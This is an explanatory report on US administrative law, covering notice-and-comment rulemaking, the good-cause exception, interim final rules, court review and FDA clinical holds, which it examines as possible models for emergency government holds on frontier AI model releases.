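# Interim Final Rules, Good Cause and Clinical Holds as Models for Emergency Controls on AI

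## How US agencies make rules and orders, and when they may act first

US federal agencies make law as well as enforce it. Congress passes a statute in broad terms and leaves an agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Department of Commerce, to fill in the detail with regulations that bind the public much as the statute does. Agencies publish more than 2,000 final regulations in an average year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must by default publish a proposal, take public comments and consider them before it issues a rule. In some situations, the Act lets an agency bind people before it hears from them.

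That second way of acting has drawn interest as a model for emergency controls on artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A government might want to stop a release for a few weeks so that its experts can test whether the model would help people break into computer systems or build weapons. It might want to do this before release because a developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

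### Power and procedure

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under section 558(b) of the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency may impose a sanction or issue a binding rule or order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." The Code defines "sanction" broadly to include any "prohibition, requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person", and a corporation counts as a person. An agency therefore needs statutory authority to instruct a company to hold back a product.

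An emergency does not expand an agency's powers. The Act's main provision for urgent cases, the good-cause exception, only excuses an agency from a procedure. If no statute lets an agency restrict the release of AI models, a rule restricting their release is unlawful, even if the agency's official is right that a model is dangerous and writes a flawless finding of good cause. A rule can also be struck down when the agency has clear statutory power but skipped steps it owed the public.

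Disputes about the government's power can arise even when nobody is arguing over comment periods. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (2026), an update to a law school casebook, includes the Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes the President to impose tariffs. A court answers such a question by reading the statute, and the government cannot gain a power that Congress left out by showing that it urgently wanted the tariffs.

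### The ordinary route to a rule

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making* (2023), sets out the default procedure for making rules, which lawyers call notice and comment.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking begins when the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the rule's text or substance or a description of the issues. Since 2023 the agency must also post a plain-language summary of at most 100 words online. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) says the reference to legal authority must be precise enough to tell people which power the agency is claiming. Courts still consult the Manual because the Department helped to shape the Act.

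Interested people may then comment by submitting data, views or arguments in writing, and the agency decides whether to hear anyone in person. The Act sets no length for the comment period. The agency must consider the comments, though it may also rely on its own files and experience.

When an agency adopts a rule, it must include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In 1947, the Department of Justice thought this did not require elaborate analysis. Agencies must now do more, because a final rule has to respond to significant comments (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*).

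Last, the rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For a "major" rule, roughly one likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the Congressional Review Act lengthens the wait to 60 days. To amend or repeal a rule, an agency must go through notice and comment again, although it can skip the 30-day wait if the new rule relieves a restriction.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is slow for reasons that courts take seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court on two of them: people get fair warning of a change in the law and a chance to be heard, and the agency gets a chance to avoid mistakes. Comments also help judges check the agency's reasoning. But the procedure is too slow for a short emergency measure, such as a three-week hold. An agency that took comments for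 only 30 days and then waited the statutory 30 days would need two months, plus time to write the proposal and read the comments.

### The exceptions

Good cause is the most important exception in an emergency. An agency may skip both the proposal and the comments when it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Any one of these grounds is enough, but the agency must include its finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule.

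In 1947 the Department of Justice explained, with examples, the three grounds for skipping notice. Notice is impracticable when it would keep the agency from doing its job in time, as when an accident investigation shows that an air safety rule has to change at once. It is unnecessary when the rule is so minor that the public has no particular interest in it. It is contrary to the public interest when advance warning would defeat the rule's purpose, and the Department's example was financial controls. Proposing a hold on AI releases could create a similar problem, because a developer that read the proposal might release its model sooner. GAO found that agencies often cite more than one ground without separating them. Courts rarely separate the grounds either, but they read the whole exception narrowly and expect evidence.

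Skipping public comment does not automatically let an agency skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. To skip the wait, the agency needs good cause under a different paragraph, section 553(d)(3), which does not list the same three grounds. Because the wait is meant to give people time to adjust to a rule, while comments let them take part in the decision, some courts have asked for less justification for skipping the wait. These courts weigh the need for speed against fairness to those who must comply. Agencies tend to give one justification for skipping both, and many courts treat the two requirements together. However, the Congressional Research Service cites a 1992 appeals court decision that an agency had good cause to skip the wait but not the comments.

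Good cause also lets an agency avoid requirements outside the Act, such as the 60-day delay for major rules. An agency that lawfully skips the published proposal also avoids the parts of the Regulatory Flexibility Act and the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act that apply only to rules that need one.

Section 553 exempts some subjects entirely, so an agency making rules on them does not have to take comments, wait before the rules take effect, or find that the matter is urgent. The most relevant exemptions here are for military and foreign affairs functions. The military exemption depends on the function rather than the agency, so a civilian agency can use it. In the 1940s, congressional committees warned against reading the foreign affairs exemption loosely. They said it covered only matters where public rulemaking "would clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences," not everything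 that crosses a border. The Department of Justice quoted that warning but read the exemption fairly broadly, concluding that it covered most of what the State Department does and the foreign affairs functions of every other agency. Section 553 also exempts agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts.

Other exceptions depend on the type of rule. An agency can issue interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules about its own organization or procedure without taking comments. Interpretive rules and policy statements do not bind the public with the force of law, so they are poorly suited to stopping anyone from doing something. Procedural rules are not much more useful for this. In February 2026 the Department of Justice changed how the Board of Immigration Appeals handles appeals, and argued that the change fell under both the procedural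 exception and the one for foreign affairs. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a federal district court rejected both arguments for the main parts of the rule. The court reasoned that the change went well beyond procedure because many people would have lost their appeals as a matter of course, and that the government's theory of foreign affairs would have covered essentially any immigration regulation. The government has appealed.

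Finally, Congress can write an exemption into another statute. In 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to issue rules for pandemic loans without regard to the Act's notice requirements. The export-control statute also has a broad exemption. A later statute is supposed to override section 553 only if it does so expressly, though courts have sometimes found it overridden by a statute that sets a different procedure without mentioning the Act.

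### Rule or order

Section 553 applies to rules but not to orders, which agencies also issue. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, and the definition expressly includes licensing.

The words "or particular" mean that a rule can bind a single company, which makes rules harder to distinguish from orders. *Fundamental Concepts*, the opening chapter of the Attorney General's manual, gives the example of an agency setting future rates for one named utility, which is rulemaking. According to the Department, the two categories differ mostly in the kind of question the agency has to answer. Rulemaking concerns the future and depends on policy judgments. Adjudication, the process that produces an order, determines the past or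 present rights of a particular party and often depends on disputed facts about that party. The Department admitted that the definitions left many cases uncertain.

A hold on one company's AI model looks like an order, because the agency would be acting against a named developer based on tests of one product, and the developer would probably dispute the tests. If the agency instead stopped the release of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, that would look like a rule, because it would be a policy judgment about a whole class of models, including ones that do not exist yet. The classification is uncertain when a hold on one company rests on a general policy about what AI models should be allowed to do. A court might treat that hold as a rule of particular applicability, and the agency would then have to follow section 553 or find an exception. If the agency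 served the company personally, it would not have to publish notice in the Federal Register, but the company would still be entitled to comment.

An agency that proceeds by order does not need good cause, which helps when time is short, but other limits apply. If a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, the procedure comes close to a trial. If the company holds a license, a term that covers almost any form of official permission, section 558(c) normally requires the agency to give written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend the license. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for willful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", so an agency can sometimes suspend first. Constitutional due process also normally requires a prior hearing, meaning a chance to answer the government before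 it takes away liberty or property. If a developer needs no license to release a model, the agency has nothing to suspend and must still find a statute that lets it give the order.

### Interim final and direct final rules

An agency that claims good cause can issue an interim final rule, which is binding immediately without a prior proposal, and take public comments afterwards. The agency typically promises to answer the significant comments and to replace the interim rule with a final rule, including any changes warranted by the comments. This practice is not in the Act. Agencies developed it themselves, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, has long encouraged it.

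The word "interim" is slightly misleading, because an interim final rule binds like any other until the agency replaces it, and in many cases the agency never does. Section 553 does not make the rule expire, so an agency that wants a temporary rule has to write an end date into it. A bill in the 118th Congress, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have ended such rules after 180 days unless the agency had begun ordinary rulemaking.

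A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency typically withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposal. This works for minor changes that nobody opposes, but it would be useless for stopping a model release because the developer could defeat the rule by objecting.

### What a court can do

A person harmed by a rule or order can usually ask a federal court to review it. The court may grant a stay, which suspends the action during the case. Section 705 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code allows this "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", and the agency may also postpone its own action if it finds that justice requires it. A stay may be the developer's only useful remedy against a short hold, because the hold could end before the judge reaches a final decision.

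If the challenger wins, the Act tells the court to "set aside" the unlawful action. Courts have traditionally understood this as vacatur, which leaves the action without legal effect. It differs from an injunction, which orders people to do something or to stop. A court can also send the matter back to the agency to correct, which is called remand. Sometimes it leaves the rule in force in the meantime, after weighing how serious the defect is against the disruption that vacatur would cause. Courts seldom do this when an agency has wrongly skipped notice and comment altogether. When the agency has only cut short the 30-day wait, some courts have only delayed the rule's effect until the full 30 days had passed.

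The scope of vacatur is now in dispute. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who never joined the lawsuit, but left open whether the same reasoning applies to vacatur, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains. The administration has asked the Court to take up that question, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. The answer would hardly matter for an order against a single developer, because that developer would be the one suing. It could matter a great deal for a hold on a whole class of models, because if courts may protect only the parties to a case, one developer could win and release its model while its competitors remained bound by the same rule.

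## Good cause in the courts, 1946 to 2014

Before passing the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, Congress considered a much narrower good-cause exception that would have let agencies skip notice and comment only "because of unavoidable lack of time or other emergency". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress rejected that wording and enacted the three-part test still in force.

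The House committee wrote that the exception, despite its broader wording, was no "escape clause" for agencies to use at will, and that an agency needed "legitimate grounds supported in law and fact". The agency would state its grounds, and a court could then decide whether they were valid. Congress's explanations of two of the grounds were less helpful because they were so similar. Notice was impracticable when it would unavoidably keep an agency from doing its work on time, and contrary to the public interest when it would unreasonably keep an agency from doing its duty. Unsurprisingly, courts rarely separate the two.

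Courts have given more weight to the committee's warning than to the breadth of the text. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, has repeatedly said that judges should read the exception narrowly and accept it only reluctantly. In 1981 it said agencies should use the exception only in emergencies, which comes close to the wording that Congress had rejected. An agency can still call notice "unnecessary" for a trivial rule that isn't urgent. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit was still giving a version of the Department of Justice's 1947 air-safety example as a case that an agency could win.

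Some members of Congress have since wanted to tighten the text. In 1981 the Senate Judiciary Committee called the exception unsatisfactory because it left so much to the agencies, and a 2017 bill would have limited it to imminent threats to public health or safety and similar emergencies. Congress has not changed the wording, so judges have worked out its meaning case by case.

### When the announcement would cause the harm

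The clearest examples of rules that would fail if people had advance warning come from the price controls of the 1970s. Many disputes over those controls went to the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court that existed from 1971 to 1992.

On August 15, 1971, President Nixon froze prices, rents and wages for 90 days by executive order. The Atlanta Falcons had already sold more than 41,000 season tickets at higher prices announced in January, and the team played five home games during the freeze. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths, Inc.* (1974), the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals held that the team had violated a lawful order and had to refund the increases, about $408,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court also accepted that the government could act without warning, because advance notice of a freeze could have led to a "massive rush to raise prices".

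A court accepted the same reasoning for a price increase. In December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the Cost of Living Council raised the ceiling on one class of domestic crude oil by a dollar a barrel without notice. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued. The Council's former director, John Dunlop, explained in an affidavit that thirty days' warning of a higher price would have hurt sales and deliveries when supply was already difficult. A producer would have had reason to hold its oil for a month and sell it for a dollar more a barrel. In *Nader v. Sawhill*, Chief Judge Tamm (1975) upheld the increase.

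The Council needed the affidavit because, in its published explanation, it had written only that it wanted to provide "immediate guidance and information". The court warned that if those words were enough, the exception would swallow the rule.

In 1979 the Department of Energy lost a case in which it had done little more than recite the phrase "good cause". A price-control statute was due to expire at midnight on April 30, 1974. That day, the department's predecessor changed its pricing formula so that refiners could no longer add the costs of newly decontrolled products, such as the solid residue called petroleum coke, to the price of gasoline. Judge Ingraham (1979), in *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Department of Energy*, wrote that reciting good cause does not create it. The agency could have foreseen the expiry, which did not require it to change the formula anyway. Besides losing on procedure,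 the agency was found to have exceeded its powers, because it had not considered the nine objectives that its statute told it to pursue.

The same court was more lenient in another Mobil case, *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Dept. of Energy* (Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, 1983), and found good cause. In early 1974, energy officials had let gas stations add up to three cents a gallon for their rising costs, but stations run by refiners faced extra restrictions and mostly did not take the increase. Independent stations had to give up the three cents or charge more than their refiner-run competitors. In April the agency issued a rule to equalize prices, again without notice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court accepted the agency's prediction that advance notice could cause price discrimination and other market disruption, given the emergency that had led Congress to control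 oil prices.

The D.C. Circuit refused to extend this reasoning to construction in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had been approving new gas pipeline facilities automatically. While proposing stricter rules, it imposed an interim version that required companies to disclose their plans and give notice before building anything. The Commission argued that companies would otherwise rush to build before the final rule and damage the environment. The court replied that companies need time to plan and build a pipeline, whereas sellers can change prices quickly. The Commission had relied on its own expertise and offered no evidence that companies could or would build faster.

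The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, asked for similar evidence in 2018 and again in 2021. The Department of Homeland Security had argued that announcing new asylum procedures would cause a surge in border crossings during the comment period. The court reasoned that announcing almost any rule prompts some people to act before it takes effect, so an agency has to show more than that.

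An agency using this argument therefore has to show that people could act on the warning during notice and comment, and that they probably would. A developer could publish a finished AI model's weights far faster than a company can build a pipeline, so an agency that wants to delay a release could probably show the first. It would still need evidence for the second, such as signs that developers had moved up earlier releases to avoid a restriction.

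### Danger to life

Courts are most receptive to good cause claims when people might die while an agency is reading comments. In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995), the Ninth Circuit upheld special operating rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had imposed on air tour operators without taking comments first. The FAA could point to seven fatal helicopter accidents in the previous nine months, and it had aimed the rules at the operators concerned.

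The evidence in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) was more general. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FAA issued a rule on suspending and revoking pilots' certificates on security grounds. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a legitimate concern about further terrorist acts involving aircraft was good cause. It did not require a series of recent incidents like the one in Hawaii, perhaps because a single further attack could have killed many people. In a 1981 case about coal mines, the same court had mentioned the "life-saving importance" of a rule to miners in an explosion, though it called the circumstances special and possibly unique.

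In *San Diego Air Sports Center v. FAA* (1989), a case brought by a skydiving business, the Ninth Circuit rejected the FAA's claim of good cause for an emergency safety rule because the agency had waited two years before issuing it. The FAA could have taken comments during those two years, and after that long a delay it could also have waited a little longer to receive them.

### Economic disruption

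Agencies have more difficulty showing good cause when the harm is financial, though they have sometimes succeeded. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Block* (1981), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Department of Agriculture to skip notice because the delay would have meant economic harm to poultry producers and shortages or higher prices for consumers. The next year, in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Devine*, it excused the Office of Personnel Management from giving notice before postponing the period in which federal employees choose their health plans. A major insurer had suffered losses, litigation in other courts had made the program's terms uncertain, and opening enrollment on schedule could have threatened the program's finances. Both agencies were reacting to court decisions they had not foreseen.

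A 1981 Eighth Circuit decision involved a similar surprise. Airlines had always agreed among themselves how to divide the takeoff and landing slots at Washington's National Airport, but in 1980 they failed to agree, with the winter holidays approaching. The FAA allocated the slots itself after a shortened comment period and made the allocation effective immediately. The court upheld this because airlines and travelers needed a schedule.

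The argument gets much weaker when only one company is in trouble. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95 percent by 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing a technology that worked. Navistar chose a different technology that did not work well enough, and kept selling its engines by using banked emission credits. In October 2011 it told EPA that the credits would run out in 2012. EPA responded in January 2012 with an interim final rule that let manufacturers sell noncompliant engines for a penalty of $1,919 each, provided that emissions stayed below two and a half times the standard. Navistar's competitors, which had paid to comply, sued.

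In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), Judge Brown wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the rule met none of the three grounds for good cause. Notice was not impracticable, because the rule averted no threat to the environment, safety or national security. Its only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". In *Block*, by contrast, an entire industry and its customers had been in danger. If one firm's losses were enough, an agency would have good cause whenever a company found a new regulation expensive. Navistar still had credits left at the oral argument, seven months after its warning, which probably weakened EPA's case.

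Notice was not unnecessary either, since the competitors plainly cared about the rule. EPA argued that the rule would not last long. Brown answered that accepting this argument would let agencies issue short-lived rules without notice for any plausible reason, whether or not anything was urgent. An agency therefore cannot defend a temporary hold merely by pointing out that it is temporary.

EPA had invoked the public-interest exception by finding that skipping notice would do no harm, but the statute requires a finding that giving notice would do harm. The court said that notice does harm only in rare circumstances. Its example, from the price-control cases, was a proposal that tips off the people whose conduct the agency wants to prevent.

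EPA's last argument was that any error was harmless because it was already taking comments on a final rule. The court rejected this too and vacated the interim rule, reasoning that an agency could otherwise excuse every mistake in an interim rule by inviting comments on its replacement. As the D.C. Circuit (2013) recounted in a later case, EPA issued the final rule three months afterwards, with higher penalties. That suggests the skipped procedure could have changed the result. FleetOwner's *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar's EGR engines*, a trade press article, reports that EPA then lost again because it had not given adequate notice of a significant change in the final rule. The second defeat had little practical effect because Navistar had already announced that it would switch to its competitors' technology.

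The money at risk in *Sorenson* was in a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fund that pays companies to caption phone calls for people with hearing loss. Sorenson Communications gave away its captioned phones with the captions switched on, and payments from the fund rose sharply. In January 2013 the FCC issued interim rules without taking comments. The rules required new users who had paid less than $75 for a phone to have a professional certify their hearing loss, and required companies to supply phones with the captions switched off.

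In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), Judge Brown held that the FCC had not proved an emergency. The Commission had written only that there "could be insufficient funds". A commissioner who partly dissented wrote that the FCC had collected $128 million for the year and that the fund had paid out $70 million of it in six months. The court thought this might be cause for concern but was hardly a crisis. It did not know when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or whether the FCC could have raised contributions temporarily or borrowed against future ones. The FCC could probably have answered those questions from its own accounts. Brown left open the possibility that a real fiscal calamity would be good cause.

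The thin evidence also undermined the final rules, which the FCC adopted after comment in August 2013. The idea of a minimum price had apparently come from a competitor's letter, which gave no evidence that one was needed or would work. The FCC relied on the letter in its interim order, then relied on the interim order to justify the final one. The court struck down the final rules as arbitrary and capricious, partly because nobody had shown any fraud for them to prevent. An agency that acts before collecting evidence runs this risk, because officials may spend the comment period defending what they have already done.

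### How closely judges check

In *Sorenson*, the D.C. Circuit also decided how much weight judges should give to an agency's own view that it has good cause, a question it had left open in *Mack Trucks*. Judges consider afresh ("de novo") whether the agency's reasons amount to good cause, since no agency has special authority to interpret the Administrative Procedure Act. They defer to its factual findings, and to the expert judgments it draws from them, under arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they ask only whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself reasonably.

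Other appeals courts had already divided over the question in a series of criminal cases. The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act requires people convicted of sex offenses to register with the state where they live or work. Congress let the Attorney General decide whether the requirement applied to people convicted before the Act. The Attorney General issued an interim rule saying that it did, skipping both the comments and the 30-day wait. Several people convicted of failing to register then challenged the rule.

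The Attorney General had said the haste was needed to remove uncertainty about whom the Act covered and to protect the public from offenders who failed to register. Seven appeals courts considered these reasons, and the Congressional Research Service has compared their decisions.

| Appeals court | Case | Standard of review | Did the Attorney General have good cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | *Gould* (2009) | Apparently de novo | Yes |
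| Sixth Circuit | *Cain* (2009) | Apparently de novo | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Dean* (2010) | Arbitrary and capricious | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Valverde* (2010) | Left open | No |
| Fifth Circuit | *Johnson* (2011) | Arbitrary and capricious | No |
| Third Circuit | *Reynolds* (2013) | Left open | No |
| Eighth Circuit | *Brewer* (2014) | Left open | No |

The standard of review does not predict the result. The government won once and lost once under each of the two standards, and the three courts that declined to choose between them said that the Attorney General would lose even under the more deferential one. The courts' real disagreement was over what counts as a reason for haste. The Fourth Circuit accepted both of the Attorney General's reasons and noted that the government had taken comments afterwards. In *Dean*, the Eleventh Circuit asked whether there was good cause to believe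 that delay would do real harm. It concluded that there was, because the rule let federal authorities catch and prosecute offenders sooner, reducing the risk of further assaults.

The other five courts found these arguments too general. Every rule removes some uncertainty, so a wish to give guidance cannot be enough. The public-safety argument only restated the purpose of the Act, and many laws exist to protect the public. Congress had also accepted some delay when it left the decision to the Attorney General instead of making it in the statute. In *Brewer*, the Eighth Circuit, quoting *Reynolds*, required an agency to "point to something specific that illustrates a particular harm" from following the ordinary procedure.

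The majority's position fits better with the rest of the case law. In the helicopter case, the FAA could point to seven fatal accidents in nine months, while the Attorney General relied on the general danger that had led Congress to pass the Act. *Jifry* is harder to reconcile with the majority's position, because the threat of terrorism was also general. But the attacks of September 11 were at least a specific event, and the FAA thought the danger might be imminent.

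The Supreme Court probably ended the argument over the standard of review in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that judges must use independent judgment on questions of law, while applying arbitrary-and-capricious review to an agency's policymaking and fact-finding. The Congressional Research Service says this closely matches the mixed standard. Courts would presumably give some deference to an agency's findings about what an AI model did in testing, but they would give none to its conclusion that those findings amounted to good cause. The practical effect may be small, because courts had been reading the exception narrowly under every standard.

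### The rise of the interim final rule

Agencies used the good cause exception routinely even as judges described it as narrow. A 2012 GAO study of rules issued from 2003 to 2010 found that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without proposing them first. They cited good cause for 77 percent of those major rules and 61 percent of the others. Agencies therefore cited good cause for roughly 27 percent of all major rules and a similar share of all other rules, though they often cited another exception as well. The Congressional Research Service counts the court cases on good cause in the dozens, while agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so most claims of good cause never reach a judge.

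Many of these rules were interim final rules, which made up about 15 percent of major rules and 4 percent of nonmajor rules in GAO's study. In 1983, the Administrative Conference proposed some procedural reforms for agencies that claim good cause, but advised against tightening the exception itself (Recommendation 83-2). In 1995, it addressed faster ways to make rules, including direct final and interim final rules (Recommendation 95-4).

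The legal scholar Michael Asimow studied interim final rules in a 1999 article subtitled *Making Haste Slowly*. He called notice and comment a "surrogate political process", meaning that it gives the public some say over rules written by unelected officials. An interim final rule still allows comments, but only once people already have to obey it.

The agency may also never respond to the comments. GAO found that agencies had not responded to comments on about a third of the major rules they had issued in interim form. A 2020 analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that agencies did not issue a superseding final rule for 69 percent of interim final rules under President Obama and 82 percent in President Trump's first term. In 2024 the Conference returned to the subject, drawing on a report on best practices by Mark Squillace. Its new Recommendation 2024-6 added nonbinding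 advice on how agencies should involve the public when they claim good cause.

For a long time, courts doubted that comments taken after a rule was issued could make up for the lack of earlier ones. One appeals court said in 1975 that hearing from people "after all the crucial decisions have been made" was different from letting critics take part in the decision. Some courts gave late comments weight only if the agency could show that it had kept an open mind about them, and others gave them no weight at all. In *Reynolds*, the Third Circuit also worried that if people could not put their objections on the record, a judge could hardly say that their comments would have made no difference. The Supreme Court was more forgiving in *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), where it accepted comments on an interim final rule as an adequate basis for the final rule that followed.

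Timing can protect an agency as well. Once a final rule replaces an interim one, courts often dismiss a procedural challenge to the interim rule as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. Sorenson could continue its case only because the FCC had refused to pay it for services provided while the interim order was in force. Another of Navistar's competitors, Daimler, challenged four certificates that let Navistar sell engines under EPA's interim penalties. By the time the D.C. Circuit wrote its opinion, the certificates had expired and no longer had any effect.

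### What an agency has to show

Courts insist that good cause depends on the facts of each case, but past losses show that an agency should put its evidence in the rule itself. In *Nader*, the government was able to supplement a thin explanation with affidavits written for the lawsuit. By 2012, when it decided *Mack Trucks*, the D.C. Circuit was stricter. EPA improved its public-interest argument in its brief, but Brown, citing a 1947 Supreme Court decision, replied that the court could not consider a justification that EPA had left out of the rule. Courts have differed on whether an agency automatically loses if it gives no formal statement of reasons, so omitting one is a needless risk.

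The agency must also act quickly once it knows about the danger. The two-year delay in *San Diego Air Sports* was an extreme case. In 2020, a federal district court in California cited several decisions in which delays of six to eight months had undermined a claim of good cause. But in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court saw no problem with the two months an agency took to prepare an emergency rule.

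An agency cannot claim good cause from an emergency that it created. In February 2001, soon after a change of president, the Department of Energy (DOE) postponed some energy-efficiency standards without notice. It said that the standards were about to take effect and that it wanted more time to consider them. In 2004 the Second Circuit called this "an emergency of DOE's own making" and struck down the postponement. Courts also generally hold that a deadline set by Congress is not good cause by itself, because an agency could then avoid taking comments by waiting until the deadline was near.

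Courts have occasionally accepted a combination of reasons that would not have been enough individually. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the Department of Agriculture had to write several complicated sets of rules in a limited period with three full-time employees. The D.C. Circuit said that neither the tight deadline nor the staff shortage would have been enough alone, but it accepted the two together. In *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1987), it held that a rule's limited duration could not by itself excuse the lack of notice. It still ruled for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, partly because the rule was temporary and the agency had already compiled a record on the subject. An agency could offer a similar combination of reasons for a short hold based on tests it had already done.

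Finally, an agency should skip no more of the procedure than the emergency requires. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the Secretary of Agriculture's weekly limits on the volume of navel oranges that growers could sell. An industry committee revised its forecasts up to the last moment, and sometimes during the week itself, so the Secretary could not announce each limit 30 days ahead. The court accepted this as good cause for skipping the 30-day wait, but not for skipping public comment, because the Secretary could have announced the committee's meetings and taken comments every week.

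## The clinical hold on drug trials, 1962 to 2026

An agency that relies on good cause has to justify its haste in every rule. The FDA can act faster on experimental drugs by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial that has not started or suspends one that has. An FDA official can impose a hold by telephone, without a finding of good cause, and the hold can stop a company from giving the drug to anyone else in the trial. The FDA issues several hundred holds a year.

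### From the 1962 amendments to the 1997 statute

The hold depends on an older ban. Since 1938, section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has prohibited anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an effective application (reprinted in Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). A company cannot collect evidence for an application without giving the drug to people, so section 505(i) exempts drugs shipped for research.

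At first the exemption came with few conditions. Around 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell sent the sedative thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as a research drug while seeking FDA's permission to sell it. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. Among other changes, they let FDA attach conditions to the research exemption, such as animal tests before human ones, regular reports, and participants' consent.

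The amendments did not mention clinical holds. FDA developed the practice under its power to set conditions, and in 1983 sought to codify it in *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Many commenters wanted more protection for the sponsor, the company or researcher responsible for a trial. One asked for 48 hours' notice of any hold imposed for safety reasons and longer notice of any other. Another accepted immediate holds where people's safety and rights were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing.

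FDA refused both requests in its 1987 final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Its reviewers had only 30 days to decide whether a trial could begin, and once it was running, the sponsor could change its direction significantly without telling FDA in advance. FDA believed that a process this fast for sponsors needed an informal and flexible way to stop trials. It agreed to give brief reasons when it imposed a hold and to specify which studies the hold covered, but it also extended its deadline for sending full written reasons from 15 days to 30.

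Some commenters disputed whether FDA should stop a trial merely because it was badly designed. FDA decided that it could, since a trial that cannot produce useful evidence exposes people to risk for nothing. But it limited this ground to later-phase trials whose plans were "clearly deficient", wording it intended to place a substantial burden on its own staff. For the earliest trials, it reviewed only safety and left design to the sponsor, to avoid discouraging new drugs.

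Congress wrote the hold into statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Section 355(i)(3) of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020) allows FDA to impose a hold at any time if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial. It also allows holds for other reasons that FDA establishes by regulation, including those already in its rules in 1997. The main new requirement gave FDA 30 days to answer a sponsor's request to lift a hold. FDA added that deadline to its regulation in 1998 through a direct final rule.

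FDA took about four years to complete notice and comment on the rule, which lets a single official stop a trial within hours. The public could comment in advance on the grounds and procedure for clinical holds. When FDA applies the rule to a particular drug, it issues an order, which doesn't require a comment period.

### How a hold works

A sponsor first files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which describes the planned trial and what is known about the drug's safety, including the results of animal tests. Nobody may give the drug to people until the IND takes effect. Under section 312.40 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA imposes a hold or tells the sponsor it can start sooner. The trial can therefore begin without FDA's approval. One exception is emergency research on patients who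 cannot give consent, for which section 312.20 requires FDA's written authorization.

FDA reviewers can send a sponsor comments and ask for more data at any time. Sponsors often have good reason to listen, but under the regulation these communications are only advisory unless a hold order comes with them.

Section 312.42 lists the permissible grounds for a clinical hold, which depend on the trial's phase. Phase 1 trials are the first in people and mainly test safety. Phase 2 and 3 trials test whether the drug works, in growing numbers of patients.

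| Type of trial | Grounds for a hold |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | An unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury; unqualified investigators; a misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete brochure for investigators; too little information to assess the risks; or, for a life-threatening disease, the exclusion of men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring |
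| Phase 2 or 3 | Any Phase 1 ground, or a plan clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives |
| Expanded access, in which patients receive an experimental drug as treatment | Failure to meet FDA's criteria for this kind of access |
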